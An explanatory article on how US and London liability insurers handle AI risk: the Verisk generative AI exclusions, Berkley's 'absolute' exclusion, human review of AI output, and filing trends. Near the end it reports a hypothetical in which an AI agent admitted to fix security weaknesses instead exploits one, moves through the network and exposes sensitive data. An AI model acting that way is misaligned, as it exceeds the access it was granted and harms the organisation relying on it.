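# AI exclusions and human oversight conditions in liability insurance

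## How does liability insurance work, and why does AI trouble it?

Liability insurance pays what a business owes to people it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the claim. Businesses that use artificial intelligence have mostly relied on liability policies that do not mention it. Since 2024, many insurers in the United States and the London market have begun to exclude losses caused by AI, while others have begun to sell cover specifically for such losses. Both groups want to know whether a person checks the system's work before it takes effect.

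A small Canadian case shows the kind of loss at issue. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was looking for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's employees later explained that it did not allow this. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The loss was purely financial, with no injury or property damage.

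### Which policy pays

Suppose an accounting firm lets an AI system answer its clients' tax questions. The system gives one client a wrong rule, and the client acts on it, loses $400,000 and sues.

The firm's general liability insurance will probably not help. It covers claims of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation, and the client has suffered none of these. In an article for the insurance broker WTW, Lior and Madhok (2025) write that a company needs errors-and-omissions insurance where AI-driven advice causes only financial harm. This insurance, called professional indemnity in Britain, covers clients' financial losses from faulty professional or technical services. A table in the insurer Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* likewise assigns wrong instructions from an AI system to errors-and-omissions cover and marks general liability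 as a rare second source, though Chubb adds that coverage depends on the policy's wording.

With slightly different facts, the claim would fall under a different policy. If an attacker tricked the chatbot into disclosing clients' tax records, the firm would turn to its cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches, hacking and system failure. If the firm were listed and its share price fell after the scandal, shareholders might sue the directors for poor oversight, which directors-and-officers insurance is designed to cover. If the firm's AI-driven robot knocked over a visitor, general liability insurance would apply.

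These policies leave gaps between them. Lior and Madhok note that a company whose AI leaks its own confidential data may find that its cyber policy does not cover the loss. Chubb gives the example of an AI tool in a finance department that pays the wrong beneficiary. Crime insurance covers fraud, but many crime policies do not cover a plain mistake. Even under errors-and-omissions insurance, the obvious policy for the accounting firm's claim, the insurer may dispute whether a machine's answer counts as a "professional service". Insurers designed this coverage to pay for an accountant's negligence, and no accountant took part in this case. In their comparison of twelve types of policy, Lior and Madhok write that professional indemnity assumes human oversight and that its application to autonomous AI is unclear.

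*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, argues that cover usually depends far more on the legal character of the claim than on the technology behind it, so one AI system can give rise to claims under several policies, depending on how the claimant's lawyers plead them. Fenwick worries that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, until some losses fall outside all of them. Fenwick writes for policyholders and so has reason to stress such gaps, but Chubb, which sells the policies, gives buyers a similar warning and traces many disputes to uncertainty about which policy should pay first.

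### What a policy contains and how a firm obtains one

In an insurance policy, the insurer promises to pay for stated kinds of loss. Exclusions remove some losses from that promise, and a carve-back, an exception within an exclusion, restores cover for stated cases. An endorsement is a document attached to the policy that changes its terms and can widen or narrow cover. It takes precedence over the general contract, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* published by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. A one-page endorsement can therefore remove cover that the main form grants in full.

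Conditions are things the insured must do before the insurer has to pay, such as reporting a claim promptly. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the part of each loss the insured bears. If the accounting firm's policy has a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible, and the firm owes its client $400,000, the insurer pays $375,000, provided no exclusion applies and the firm has met the conditions.

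An insurer that does not want to cover unchecked AI work can exclude a kind of loss, such as claims over tax answers that no accountant has read. Alternatively, it can cover all the answers but set a condition on the firm's own conduct, such as having an accountant read each one.

To buy the policy, the firm fills in an application, usually with a broker's help. An underwriter, the person at the insurer who decides which risks to accept, reads it and asks further questions. For firms using AI, Lior and Madhok write, these may now include whether AI makes decisions, how the firm prevents bias, what happens if the system fails, and whether a human can override it. The underwriter then declines the business or offers a price and terms (a limit, a deductible, perhaps some endorsements). Business policies commonly run for a year, and the insurer can revise any of this at renewal. Fenwick advises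 firms to reread the whole contract then, since an insurer can narrow cover by changing a definition or adding an application question, as well as by adding a conspicuous AI exclusion.

### How insurers set the premium

The price of insurance is the premium. Unlike the maker of a can of soup, an insurer does not know what its product will cost when it sells it, and so it has to estimate:

premium = expected losses + expenses + a charge for uncertainty

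expected losses = claim frequency × average claim cost

Werner and Modlin's textbook on setting insurance prices, published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives an example with 2,000,000 insured units. These produce 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5%, and the claims cost $300 million, or $3,000 each. Expected losses are 5% of $3,000, or $150 per unit. The average premium is $200, which leaves $50 for everything else, including brokers' commissions, office costs, taxes, and the cost of investigating and defending claims.

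Werner and Modlin call the last term underwriting profit. They justify it on the grounds that the insurer takes the risk that premiums will fall short of claims, must hold capital against that risk, and is entitled to a reasonable return on the capital. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* notes that some pricing methods build the uncertainty into the formula. Either way, an underwriter who is less sure of the expected losses has reason to charge more, even if the best estimate stays the same.

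Insurers normally use past claims, adjusted for changes since, to estimate how often claims will occur and what they will cost on average, but there are few past claims involving AI. Lior and Madhok report that insurers fall back on analogies with older technology claims and on imagined scenarios, and that some are collecting lawsuits and near misses in their own databases. Defence costs may also rise because it can be hard to show why a model gave the answer it did, as Chubb observes. A single fault can cause many losses, which insurers call accumulation, and the charge for uncertainty has to allow for this. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims.

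AI-related claims have started to arrive, at least against lawyers. Seven of 13 insurers of law firms saw these claims increase over the past year, according to Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*. In the first several of these annual surveys, underwriters were worried about AI but had seen no claims from it. The new finding is of little use for pricing because it omits how many claims each insurer received, how many firms each insured and what the claims cost. Nobody can calculate claim frequency or average cost without those figures. Claims could also have risen only because legal professionals were using AI more, even if each use was no more likely to go wrong. Snape cites a separate industry report in which 69% of them used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier.

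Werner and Modlin also hold that a policy with a much higher risk of loss should carry a higher premium, as cover for a steelworker on a tall building costs more than cover for an office clerk. To follow that principle, an underwriter must be able to tell high risks from low ones, which adverse selection and moral hazard make harder. Adverse selection is the tendency of people with a higher than average chance of loss to seek more insurance than others do. Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care once an insurer bears the cost of their mistakes. Among accounting firms, the keenest buyers of AI cover may be those that have already stopped checking their systems' answers, and a firm that still checks them may stop once it has the policy.

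### Silent AI and the precedent of silent cyber

Many business policies cover every loss in a given category unless an exclusion removes it, as the law firm Covington's *The Noise About Silent Cyber Insurance Coverage* (2020) explains. Old policies therefore cover new causes of loss without anyone deciding that they should. The insurance industry uses "silent AI" to mean AI risk under a policy that neither grants nor excludes cover for it. Affirmative AI cover names AI-caused losses and promises to pay for them.

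Insurers have faced a similar problem with computer attacks. *Silent Cyber*, a presentation by the broker Marsh, gives the example of an attack that makes a heating system overheat and explode, injuring people. The injured would claim under general liability insurance, which insurers had priced without considering hackers.

The best-known dispute concerned property insurance. In 2017, the NotPetya malware damaged more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck. Its insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for hostile or warlike action, and a state appellate court ruled against them, with about $700 million at stake. The parties later settled on confidential terms, as InformationWeek's *Merck's Cyberattack Settlement* recounts. The insurers had tried to apply an exclusion meant for war to a cause of loss their policies did not address.

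Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority was already telling insurers to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. Its *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) suggested that they charge for the extra risk and cover it openly, exclude it, or cap it with a specific limit. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, went further. Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, announced that every policy would have to either exclude cyber losses or affirm cover for them, starting with property damage policies in January 2020 and extending to liability over the following two years. Marsh complained that insurers rushing to comply had often written overly broad exclusions. Buyers who lost cover this way could turn to dedicated cyber policies, a market that Lyons describes as booming.

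Lyons and Fenwick see the same pattern repeating faster with AI. The first two stages do look alike, with unpriced losses followed by exclusions. The third stage, separate insurance, is less certain. Lior's research found that insurers expect mainstream policies to absorb AI risks once there is more data, which would make separate AI insurance temporary. AI also differs because a data breach is a recognisable event, whereas Chubb expects most AI losses to look like familiar claims for negligent advice, discrimination or injury. An AI exclusion may therefore remove part of the cover for ordinary professional mistakes, and that part grows as a profession uses AI for more of its work.

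### Who checks the system's work

Underwriters generally favour what the trade calls a "human in the loop" for important decisions. One reason, according to Lior and Madhok, is that if something then goes wrong, the cause is likely to be human error, which traditional insurance readily covers. But people use the phrase for arrangements that would have very different effects on losses.

In human review, a person examines an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. For example, a lawyer might look up every case an AI system has cited before filing the document in court. Snape reports that the Rhode Island Supreme Court called for such checks in guidance issued in June 2026.

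Sign-off is the recorded approval that ends a review, whether or not the review was careful. An accountant who clicks "approve" on an AI-drafted tax return leaves the same record whether they spent an hour on it or three seconds. An insurer that reads the record later may learn only that somebody approved the return and when.

Monitoring means people check samples or watch alarms and can stop the system, but don't approve each output. Staff at the accounting firm might read fifty of the chatbot's conversations every Friday and switch it off if they found a serious error. Clients who had acted on a wrong answer on Tuesday would already have been harmed, but the firm could limit how many more were.

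An AI system operates autonomously when its outputs or actions take effect without human review. Air Canada's chatbot did so because its answer went straight to the customer. People can still monitor an autonomous system.

An insurer has two ways to influence which of these arrangements a firm adopts. It can refuse cover by declining the firm, excluding unreviewed work, or making review a condition of payment. Or it can cover the work either way and charge more if nobody reviews it. An underwriter can refuse cover without estimating how many claims review prevents and how much they would have cost, but needs those estimates to base the price difference on evidence.

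## What do the AI exclusions say, and do they spare work that a human has checked?

The best-known AI exclusions in American liability policies make no exception for work that a person has checked. Some apply only to generative AI and others to almost any software that makes predictions, and they differ in how close a link they require between the AI and the loss. Human review can prevent a claim, but if the reviewer misses an error, the review rarely restores coverage for the resulting loss.

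### The three Verisk forms

Most American general liability policies build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO issued three endorsements on generative AI for use from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to attach one to a given policy.

The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed all three forms. The standard policy's two main parts are Coverage A, which pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, which pays for personal and advertising injury. CG 40 47 removes losses arising out of generative AI from both parts. CG 40 48 removes them only from Coverage B, so the firm keeps its Coverage A protection. CG 35 08 modifies separate products and completed operations cover, which pays for injury or damage from goods a firm has sold or work it has finished.

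In one short sentence, each form excludes coverage for the listed kinds of injury "arising out of" generative AI. All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can "create content or responses". Such content includes, but is not limited to, text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk took the definition from government sources and the NAIC, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

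The forms do not specify whose AI counts, so a picture that a freelance designer generated could trigger them as easily as one the policyholder generated. They contain no carve-back. They also omit the word "use" and require only that the injury arise out of the generative AI, which might mean its output, a malfunction, or its presence somewhere in a product.

The definition also depends on what a system can do, not on what it did in the case at hand. Read literally, it includes a model that can write text even if the firm used it only to sort photographs. The word "responses" is also loose. In Lyons's example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes defective goods, an insurer could call each pass or fail a response. The manufacturer would answer that nobody calls such a system generative, and it could cite Independent Agent's distinction between ordinary AI, which processes data and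 makes decisions, and generative AI, which creates new content.

The same ISO filing contained new exclusions for assault and human trafficking, which are longer than the AI exclusions. The assault exclusion bars claims over the assault itself and claims that the policyholder was negligent in hiring, training, supervising or monitoring the person who committed it. The AI forms have no such list. A firm accused of supervising a chatbot badly could therefore argue that ISO would have listed negligent supervision in the AI forms if it had meant to exclude it. This argument has two weaknesses. The list in the assault form concerns the supervision of people, and an injury that follows from a chatbot's answer still arises out of the chatbot, whatever the injured person accuses the firm of doing wrong.

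### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went much further in an exclusion it titled "absolute" (form PC 51380, June 2024). Berkley wrote it for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary liability insurance, the last of which covers people who run employee benefit plans. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth quoted the exclusion in full in *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, published in National Law Review.

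The form bars payment on claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of four things. The broadest is the use, deployment or development of AI, actual or alleged, "by any person or entity". Berkley added six examples, which do not limit the general words:

- content or communications that somebody made or spread with AI;
- the policyholder's failure to detect AI content from a third party, such as a faked voice on the telephone;
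- inadequate policies, practices, procedures or training on AI, or the lack of any;
- breach of a legal duty in creating, using, detecting or containing AI;
- products or services that incorporate AI;
- statements or promises by a chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada would fit the last example exactly.

The other three grounds concern the company's own statements about AI, breaches of laws that regulate AI, and demands or legal requirements that the company investigate or respond to AI risks. Hunton expects Berkley to use the ground on statements first, against shareholder suits alleging that a company exaggerated its AI. In *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh point out that an insurer could also apply it when shareholders sue a company for disclosing too little about its use of AI.

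Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content, so the system need not be generative. A bank's fraud filter and a retailer's sales forecasting software would probably qualify. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers, notes that the literal wording could apply to machine assistance that companies relied on for years before generative tools arrived.

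The example about policies, practices, procedures and training matters most for human review. Suppose the accounting firm from the previous section never had anyone check its system's tax answers, and the client sues over that failure. The form explicitly excludes claims over deficient practices like this one. If the firm did have a review rule but an accountant followed it carelessly, the claim would still arise out of the use of AI, and the example about legal duties would probably apply as well.

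Berkley's exclusion applies whether a firm reviews all of its AI output or none of it. The text does not contain the word "oversight", but lawyers interpret it as covering claims over failure to oversee AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM lists breach of a duty to oversee AI among the claims that absolute exclusions bar. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* also treats a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks as excluded.

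### Narrower and looser wordings

Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion applies to fewer systems than Berkley's. According to Policyholder Pulse, Hamilton defines generative AI as systems that produce text, imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to a user's prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. But the exclusion requires a looser causal link. It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the use of such systems, which could include claims where a chatbot was involved but did not cause the loss.

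*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause that has the same causal wording but applies only to use "by the insured". That limit helps a firm whose supplier used AI without telling it, since the supplier is not normally an insured. A sample professional liability exclusion in the article by Fehling and colleagues applies instead to any party's use of AI, and to claims related to that use "in whole, or in part".

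None of these clauses mentions review, approval or supervision as a reason to pay. Policyholders can try to negotiate an exception. In *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, the law firm Jones Day suggests asking for one that covers incidental use of AI.

### Why approval does not restore the cover

When a client sues over bad work, the court asks who failed to take reasonable care, and that may well be the person who approved it. The exclusion depends only on whether the loss arose out of AI. A reviewer can be at fault for a loss that also arose out of AI, because missing a chatbot's mistake adds a human cause without removing the chatbot's part in the loss.

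Crawford (2026) explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that American courts read "arising out of" broadly, requiring a causal connection but not direct causation. The law firm Shumaker likewise warns in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that AI need not be the only cause. The dispute may be about whether AI was connected closely enough to the harm. Fehling and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human decisions. The exclusions they discuss are not limited to decisions that a machine made alone, so insurers can invoke them even when a person made the final decision.

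In Crawford's example, an email program suggests a reply containing a crucial typo, an employee sends it without proofreading, and somebody loses money. This would ordinarily be human error, but under a broad enough AI exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay because AI wrote the typo. Such an exclusion can thus remove the ready cover for human error that Lior and Madhok cited as one reason for underwriters to favour human review.

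Human review helps the policyholder most when the record shows that the person, not the AI, introduced the error. If an accountant replaced the system's correct figure with a wrong one, or discarded its draft and started again, the draft played little part in the loss. A saved draft with the accountant's changes marked would be much better evidence of this than a sign-off alone, which shows who approved the document but not who wrote the faulty line. Gaps in the record may also hurt the insurer, because in most American states it has to prove that an exclusion applies.

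### Three cases

The table applies four kinds of cover to three losses. In each loss, the AI made the mistake and a person approved the work without noticing it. The results are the likely outcomes under the policy wording, before considering any arguments the policyholder might make.

| Cover | Advertising copy harms a rival | Part injures a customer | Signed advice costs a client money |
|---|---|---|---|
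| General liability with CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded | Outside this cover anyway |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | Excluded | Still covered | Outside this cover anyway |
| Products cover with CG 35 08 | Outside this cover anyway | Excluded | Outside this cover anyway |
| Errors-and-omissions with Berkley's form | Excluded, if the policy covers advertising at all | Usually outside this cover | Excluded |

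Suppose a marketing employee asks a chatbot to compare the firm's child seat with a rival's. The draft falsely states that the rival's seat failed a crash test. The employee tightens the prose and publishes it, and the rival sues. Coverage B would ordinarily pay for this kind of claim. If CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 is attached to the policy, the insurer can refuse, because generative AI produced the false statement and the employee's editing left it in place. The exclusion applies whether the firm built or bought the chatbot, and Lathrop GPM thinks even incidental use of generative AI may be enough to trigger it.

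The result should change if the chatbot's draft was harmless and the employee added the crash test line. The chatbot would then have written most of the advertisement but not the statement that did the damage. Because the exclusion concerns the origin of the injury rather than the history of the document, it should not be enough for an insurer to argue that there would have been no advertisement without the draft. The insurer would have a better chance of avoiding the claim under Hamilton's broader wording, "in any way involving".

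The firm may also have another policy that could cover the claim. Fenwick notes that if AI-written marketing copy infringes someone's intellectual property, the claim might fall under technology errors-and-omissions or media liability insurance instead, though those policies may have their own AI exclusions.

Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to design a lighter ladder bracket, checks the stress calculations and signs the drawing. The bracket snaps and a customer breaks a leg. CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 both exclude the injury despite the engineer's review. CG 40 48 does not exclude it, so two manufacturers with identical brackets and reviews could get opposite coverage decisions, depending on which endorsement their insurer chose.

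The manufacturer might still contest whether the tool was generative AI. Verisk's definition requires a system that learned from data. Some design software finds a light, strong shape by applying fixed equations, and would fall outside the definition even if it produced equally strange brackets. Berkley's broader definition might include such software. Berkley's example about products "incorporating" AI would not fit a steel bracket, which contains no AI, but the general wording about any use of AI would.

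A second defence is causation. If the bracket broke because a supplier delivered bad steel, and a conventionally designed bracket would also have broken, then the injury did not arise out of the design tool. If the bad steel broke the bracket only because the AI design was thinner, both causes contributed and the exclusion probably applies.

The AI's role can be even more remote. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a warning from the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, a company that sells AI-assisted accident investigations. If an organisation used AI to investigate an accident and choose corrective measures, and a worker was later hurt partly because of the AI's output, the insurer could deny the claim under CG 40 47. People would have read the AI's report, decided what to do and carried it out before the injury. A court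 would have to decide how many human steps break the connection between the AI's output and the injury, and the form contains no guidance on this.

**Signed professional advice.** Suppose the accounting firm's system drafts a tax answer, an accountant reads, signs and sends it, and the client loses $400,000 because it is wrong. The Verisk forms don't matter here, because general liability insurance would not have paid anyway. If the firm's errors-and-omissions policy contains Berkley's exclusion, the claim is excluded because it arises out of the use of AI, even though an accountant signed the answer. Independent Agent reaches the same conclusion about a negligence claim over an AI system that reviews contracts.

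An accountant's signature on AI-assisted work is valuable if the policy contains no AI exclusion. Crawford warns that an insurer may argue that a professional who passed on unverified AI output, without supervising it, never rendered a "professional service". An accountant who read the draft, tested it against the tax code and corrected parts of it has a good answer to that argument, and a better one than an accountant who only clicked "approve". Human review can therefore help establish that the policy covers the work, but it may still not overcome an exclusion for AI-related work.

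### How policyholders can fight the exclusions

Most published commentary on these clauses comes from lawyers who advise policyholders. These lawyers have reason to make the exclusions sound alarming when a client is choosing a policy and beatable when a client has a claim, but their arguments rest on established principles of insurance law.

American courts interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity against the insurer, which chose the words. Policyholder Pulse argues that a claim must fall "plainly and clearly" within the exclusion. Hunton thinks policyholders could challenge Berkley's definition of AI, because few of the brokers who sell these policies, the risk managers who buy them and the judges who interpret them know how a given system produces its output.

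An insurer would answer that broad words are not necessarily ambiguous. According to Crawford's article, courts construe exclusions narrowly but construe "arising out of" broadly. The rule that courts construe ambiguous wording against the insurer helps policyholders when a phrase has two reasonable meanings, so it could preserve coverage for a manufacturer whose vision system only sorts parts. It is much less help to a firm that published a chatbot's false statement, because a chatbot is generative AI on any reading.

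Policyholders can also argue that an exclusion is so broad that it leaves the policy covering almost nothing. Courts have often refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the promised cover. Policyholder Pulse expects that almost any claim will soon have some connection with AI. Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's wording and argues that buyers would scoff at the result.

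The type of policy matters a great deal here. A restaurant with CG 40 47 on its general liability policy still has cover when a customer slips on a wet floor, and its insurer can fairly say that the policy covers most of what it did before. A software company whose products all use AI has a far stronger case against Berkley's form on its errors-and-omissions policy. The insurer might reply that the company knew what it was buying and could have bought AI cover elsewhere. As AI spreads through ordinary office software, the restaurant's position will become more like the software company's.

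Many lawsuits have more than one cause or make more than one accusation, which gives the policyholder another argument for cover. Suppose the rival in the child seat case also sues over lies that a salesperson told at a trade fair. If any part of a suit may be covered, the insurer must generally defend all of it, according to Policyholder Pulse. For a small firm, that defence may be worth more than cover for the eventual damages. Courts have also found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, as with the bad steel.

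Insurers have tried to block the argument from several causes through their wording. The sample exclusion that Fehling and colleagues quote removes the duty to defend claims related to AI even "in part", and the phrase "in any way involving" has a similar purpose. Verisk's forms contain neither phrase, so the argument is most promising against them.

The date of the injury can also matter. Many general liability policies cover injury that occurs while they are in force, so a 2023 policy may pay for a claim that arrives in 2027. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that the older wording covered the loss. An insurer would say the exclusion only clarified what it had always intended. PropertyCasualty360's commentary on the Verisk forms supports both sides. It describes the endorsements as clarifying that ISO's general liability products were never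 written with generative AI in mind, but concludes that attaching one will generally reduce coverage.

### No court has yet decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the scope of any of these AI exclusions. The law firm SDV, in *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, lists the breadth of the new generative AI exclusion as an open question, and Lyons describes the disputes as still to come. The first rulings may differ from state to state, because state law mainly governs American insurance contracts.

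Insurance Journal reported in *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) that a Delaware judge held that Meta's insurers need not defend it against thousands of suits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children. The 2026 ruling did not concern an AI exclusion. General liability insurance covers accidents, and in the judge's view the suits described deliberate acts. Shumaker expects insurers to argue similarly that harm from an AI system is not an accident if the company deployed the system deliberately. A policyholder could therefore show that an AI exclusion does not apply and still be denied coverage because the harm was not an accident.

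## How far have AI exclusions spread, and why?

By November 2026, more than 60 American insurance groups had filed AI exclusions with state regulators, who had rarely refused them, but most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. A customer loses cover only when an underwriter attaches an exclusion to their policy, and an exclusion can be written, filed and allowed without reaching that step. The available figures cover only the earlier steps, and nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion.

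### From one form to thousands of filings

The form for Berkley's absolute exclusion is dated June 2024, but Berkley introduced it in 2025, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. ISO published its six generative AI forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Regulators had not yet decided, according to Recamara's *Major insurers seek approval to limit liability for AI-related claims*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. But AIG also said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from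 AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Insurers could use the ISO forms from 1 January 2026, and filings rose quickly. Insuraviews, a company that turns state filings into searchable data, examined more than 40,000 forms of all kinds filed between 1 January and 21 April. About 15,000 were exclusions, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents. These include exclusions for war, human trafficking and "forever chemicals", so the number about AI is much smaller.

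Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted only generative AI exclusions in the lines of insurance that contractors buy. Rosanes reports that the marketplace found 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning the insurer could already use the form.

Each record is a filing, not a policy, and the records far outnumber the insurers. A group that files one form in 50 jurisdictions creates 50 records, and more if its subsidiaries file separately. Sixty groups doing this once each would create 3,000. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 groups have filed and that some have not implemented their exclusions. CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and Fairfax among the filers, which include some of the largest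 insurers in the country.

The last step, adoption by insurers, is the hardest to measure. In July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes reported in a September headline that the general liability exclusion was on "thousands" of policies. Two days later, Rosanes wrote in *Most carriers are silent on AI* (2026) that most insurers had not addressed AI at all. Both can be true, since thousands of policies are a small part of the American market.

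Filing counts also omit some exclusions because surplus lines insurers, which take risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, generally do not have to file their forms with state regulators. Much of the American business at Lloyd's is surplus lines insurance.

### What regulators and reinsurers have done

Two very different approval rates for AI exclusions have been published. The better-known one comes from The Information's April 2026 report, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. According to CSIS's summary of that report, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews found an approval rate of just over 41% in filings from about the same months.

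Insuraviews also found that regulators had rejected less than 1% of the filings, so they had approved more than 97% of those they had decided on. The lower figure therefore does not mean that regulators were resisting. Insurers had probably withdrawn the remaining filings or were still waiting for a decision. In some states, an insurer can also treat a form as approved if the regulator does not reject it within a set time.

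Big "I" reports that regulators who objected did so because the exclusion was too broad, did not define generative AI properly, removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer in court, or conflicted with new state AI laws. The ISO forms contain a definition and do not mention the duty to defend, which may help explain why they pass so easily. None of these objections concerned the lack of an exception for work that a person had checked. Insuraviews' presenters predict that some insurers will add carve-backs for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an outsider can audit.

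Reinsurers, which insure insurers, could spread exclusions faster than regulators could stop them. If a reinsurer stops covering AI losses, an insurer that still covers them must bear them alone and may prefer to exclude them too. Such pressure is plausible but undocumented. CSIS lists reinsurance contracts among the places where the rules on AI are being written, but it gives no example or figure. Reinsurers do not appear to have published how many of their contracts excluded AI at the January 2026 renewals, and most contracts due for renewal in January 2027 had yet to take effect in early December 2026.

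### Which kinds of insurance have changed most

Insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, according to Big “I”. These policies pay when a loss exceeds the limit of the policy beneath them. Suppose a manufacturer has $1 million of general liability cover and an excess policy for the next $5 million, and a part designed by AI causes an injury costing $3 million. If only the excess policy excludes AI, the first insurer pays $1 million and the manufacturer owes the other $2 million. Reading the main policy would not reveal this gap. Fenwick warns of competing exclusions between layers of cover, and Insuraviews' presenters expect insurers of the lower layers to add AI exclusions too.

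Some general liability insurers have chosen the full exclusion, and others have chosen one limited to personal and advertising injury. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management that the first court disputes over AI exclusions might involve directors-and-officers and errors-and-omissions policies, because many AI lawsuits concern what companies told shareholders and how they governed their use of AI.

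In London, a policy may exclude some AI losses without mentioning AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, reviewed its model cyber clauses in 2024. Many of the clauses define a computer system to include software, and the association treats AI as a kind of software. A property or liability policy that excludes all losses from computer systems could therefore exclude an AI loss too. The cyber exclusions that spread after 2019, described earlier, may have excluded some AI losses before anyone wrote a specific AI exclusion.

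Insurers can also cover AI losses but cap what they pay. CSIS describes such caps in cyber and errors-and-omissions policies. If the accounting firm in the earlier examples had a $1 million policy with a $100,000 cap on AI losses, it would have to pay at least $300,000 of its client's $400,000 claim itself. A count of exclusions would not include this policy.

A widely reproduced table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, makes the loss of cover look more complete than it is. The table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, shows whether eight kinds of insurance cover 14 AI risks, and CSIS counts 90 of its 112 cells as "excluded". But most kinds of insurance have never covered most kinds of loss. Cyber insurance, for example, does not normally pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved. A business needs only one policy to cover a given risk, and CSIS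 notes that cover remains for bodily injury and property damage, privacy breaches, and discrimination by hiring tools. An exclusion is more worrying when no other policy in the table covers the risk.

### Cyber insurers and AI agents

Cyber insurers have mostly explained how their existing wording applies to AI, without adding exclusions. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, August 2026) bases this finding on Reuters interviews with eight executives, as well as analysts. QBE said it would still pay when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said customers wanted AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover.

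The difference has a commercial reason. A general liability policy that excludes generative AI still covers most of the risks that businesses buy it for. Businesses buy cyber insurance specifically to cover software failures and attacks, so a cyber policy that excluded AI would lose much of its value as both attackers and companies adopted AI.

Phillips is more critical, arguing that insurers too often choose either blanket exclusions or silence, and that both weaken cyber insurance. However, the filings Phillips cites came from property and casualty insurers in general, so they do not show how many cyber policies exclude AI. The Reuters interviews are not reliable evidence of this either, because executives who sell cyber insurance have an incentive to reassure their customers. A count of cyber policies whose wording excludes AI would be better evidence than either source.

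AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves after an initial instruction, are difficult for cyber insurers even when a policy has no AI exclusion. Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attacker taking down a server. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This looks like a data breach, but there was no attacker and the company gave the agent access deliberately, so an insurer could argue that no security event took place.

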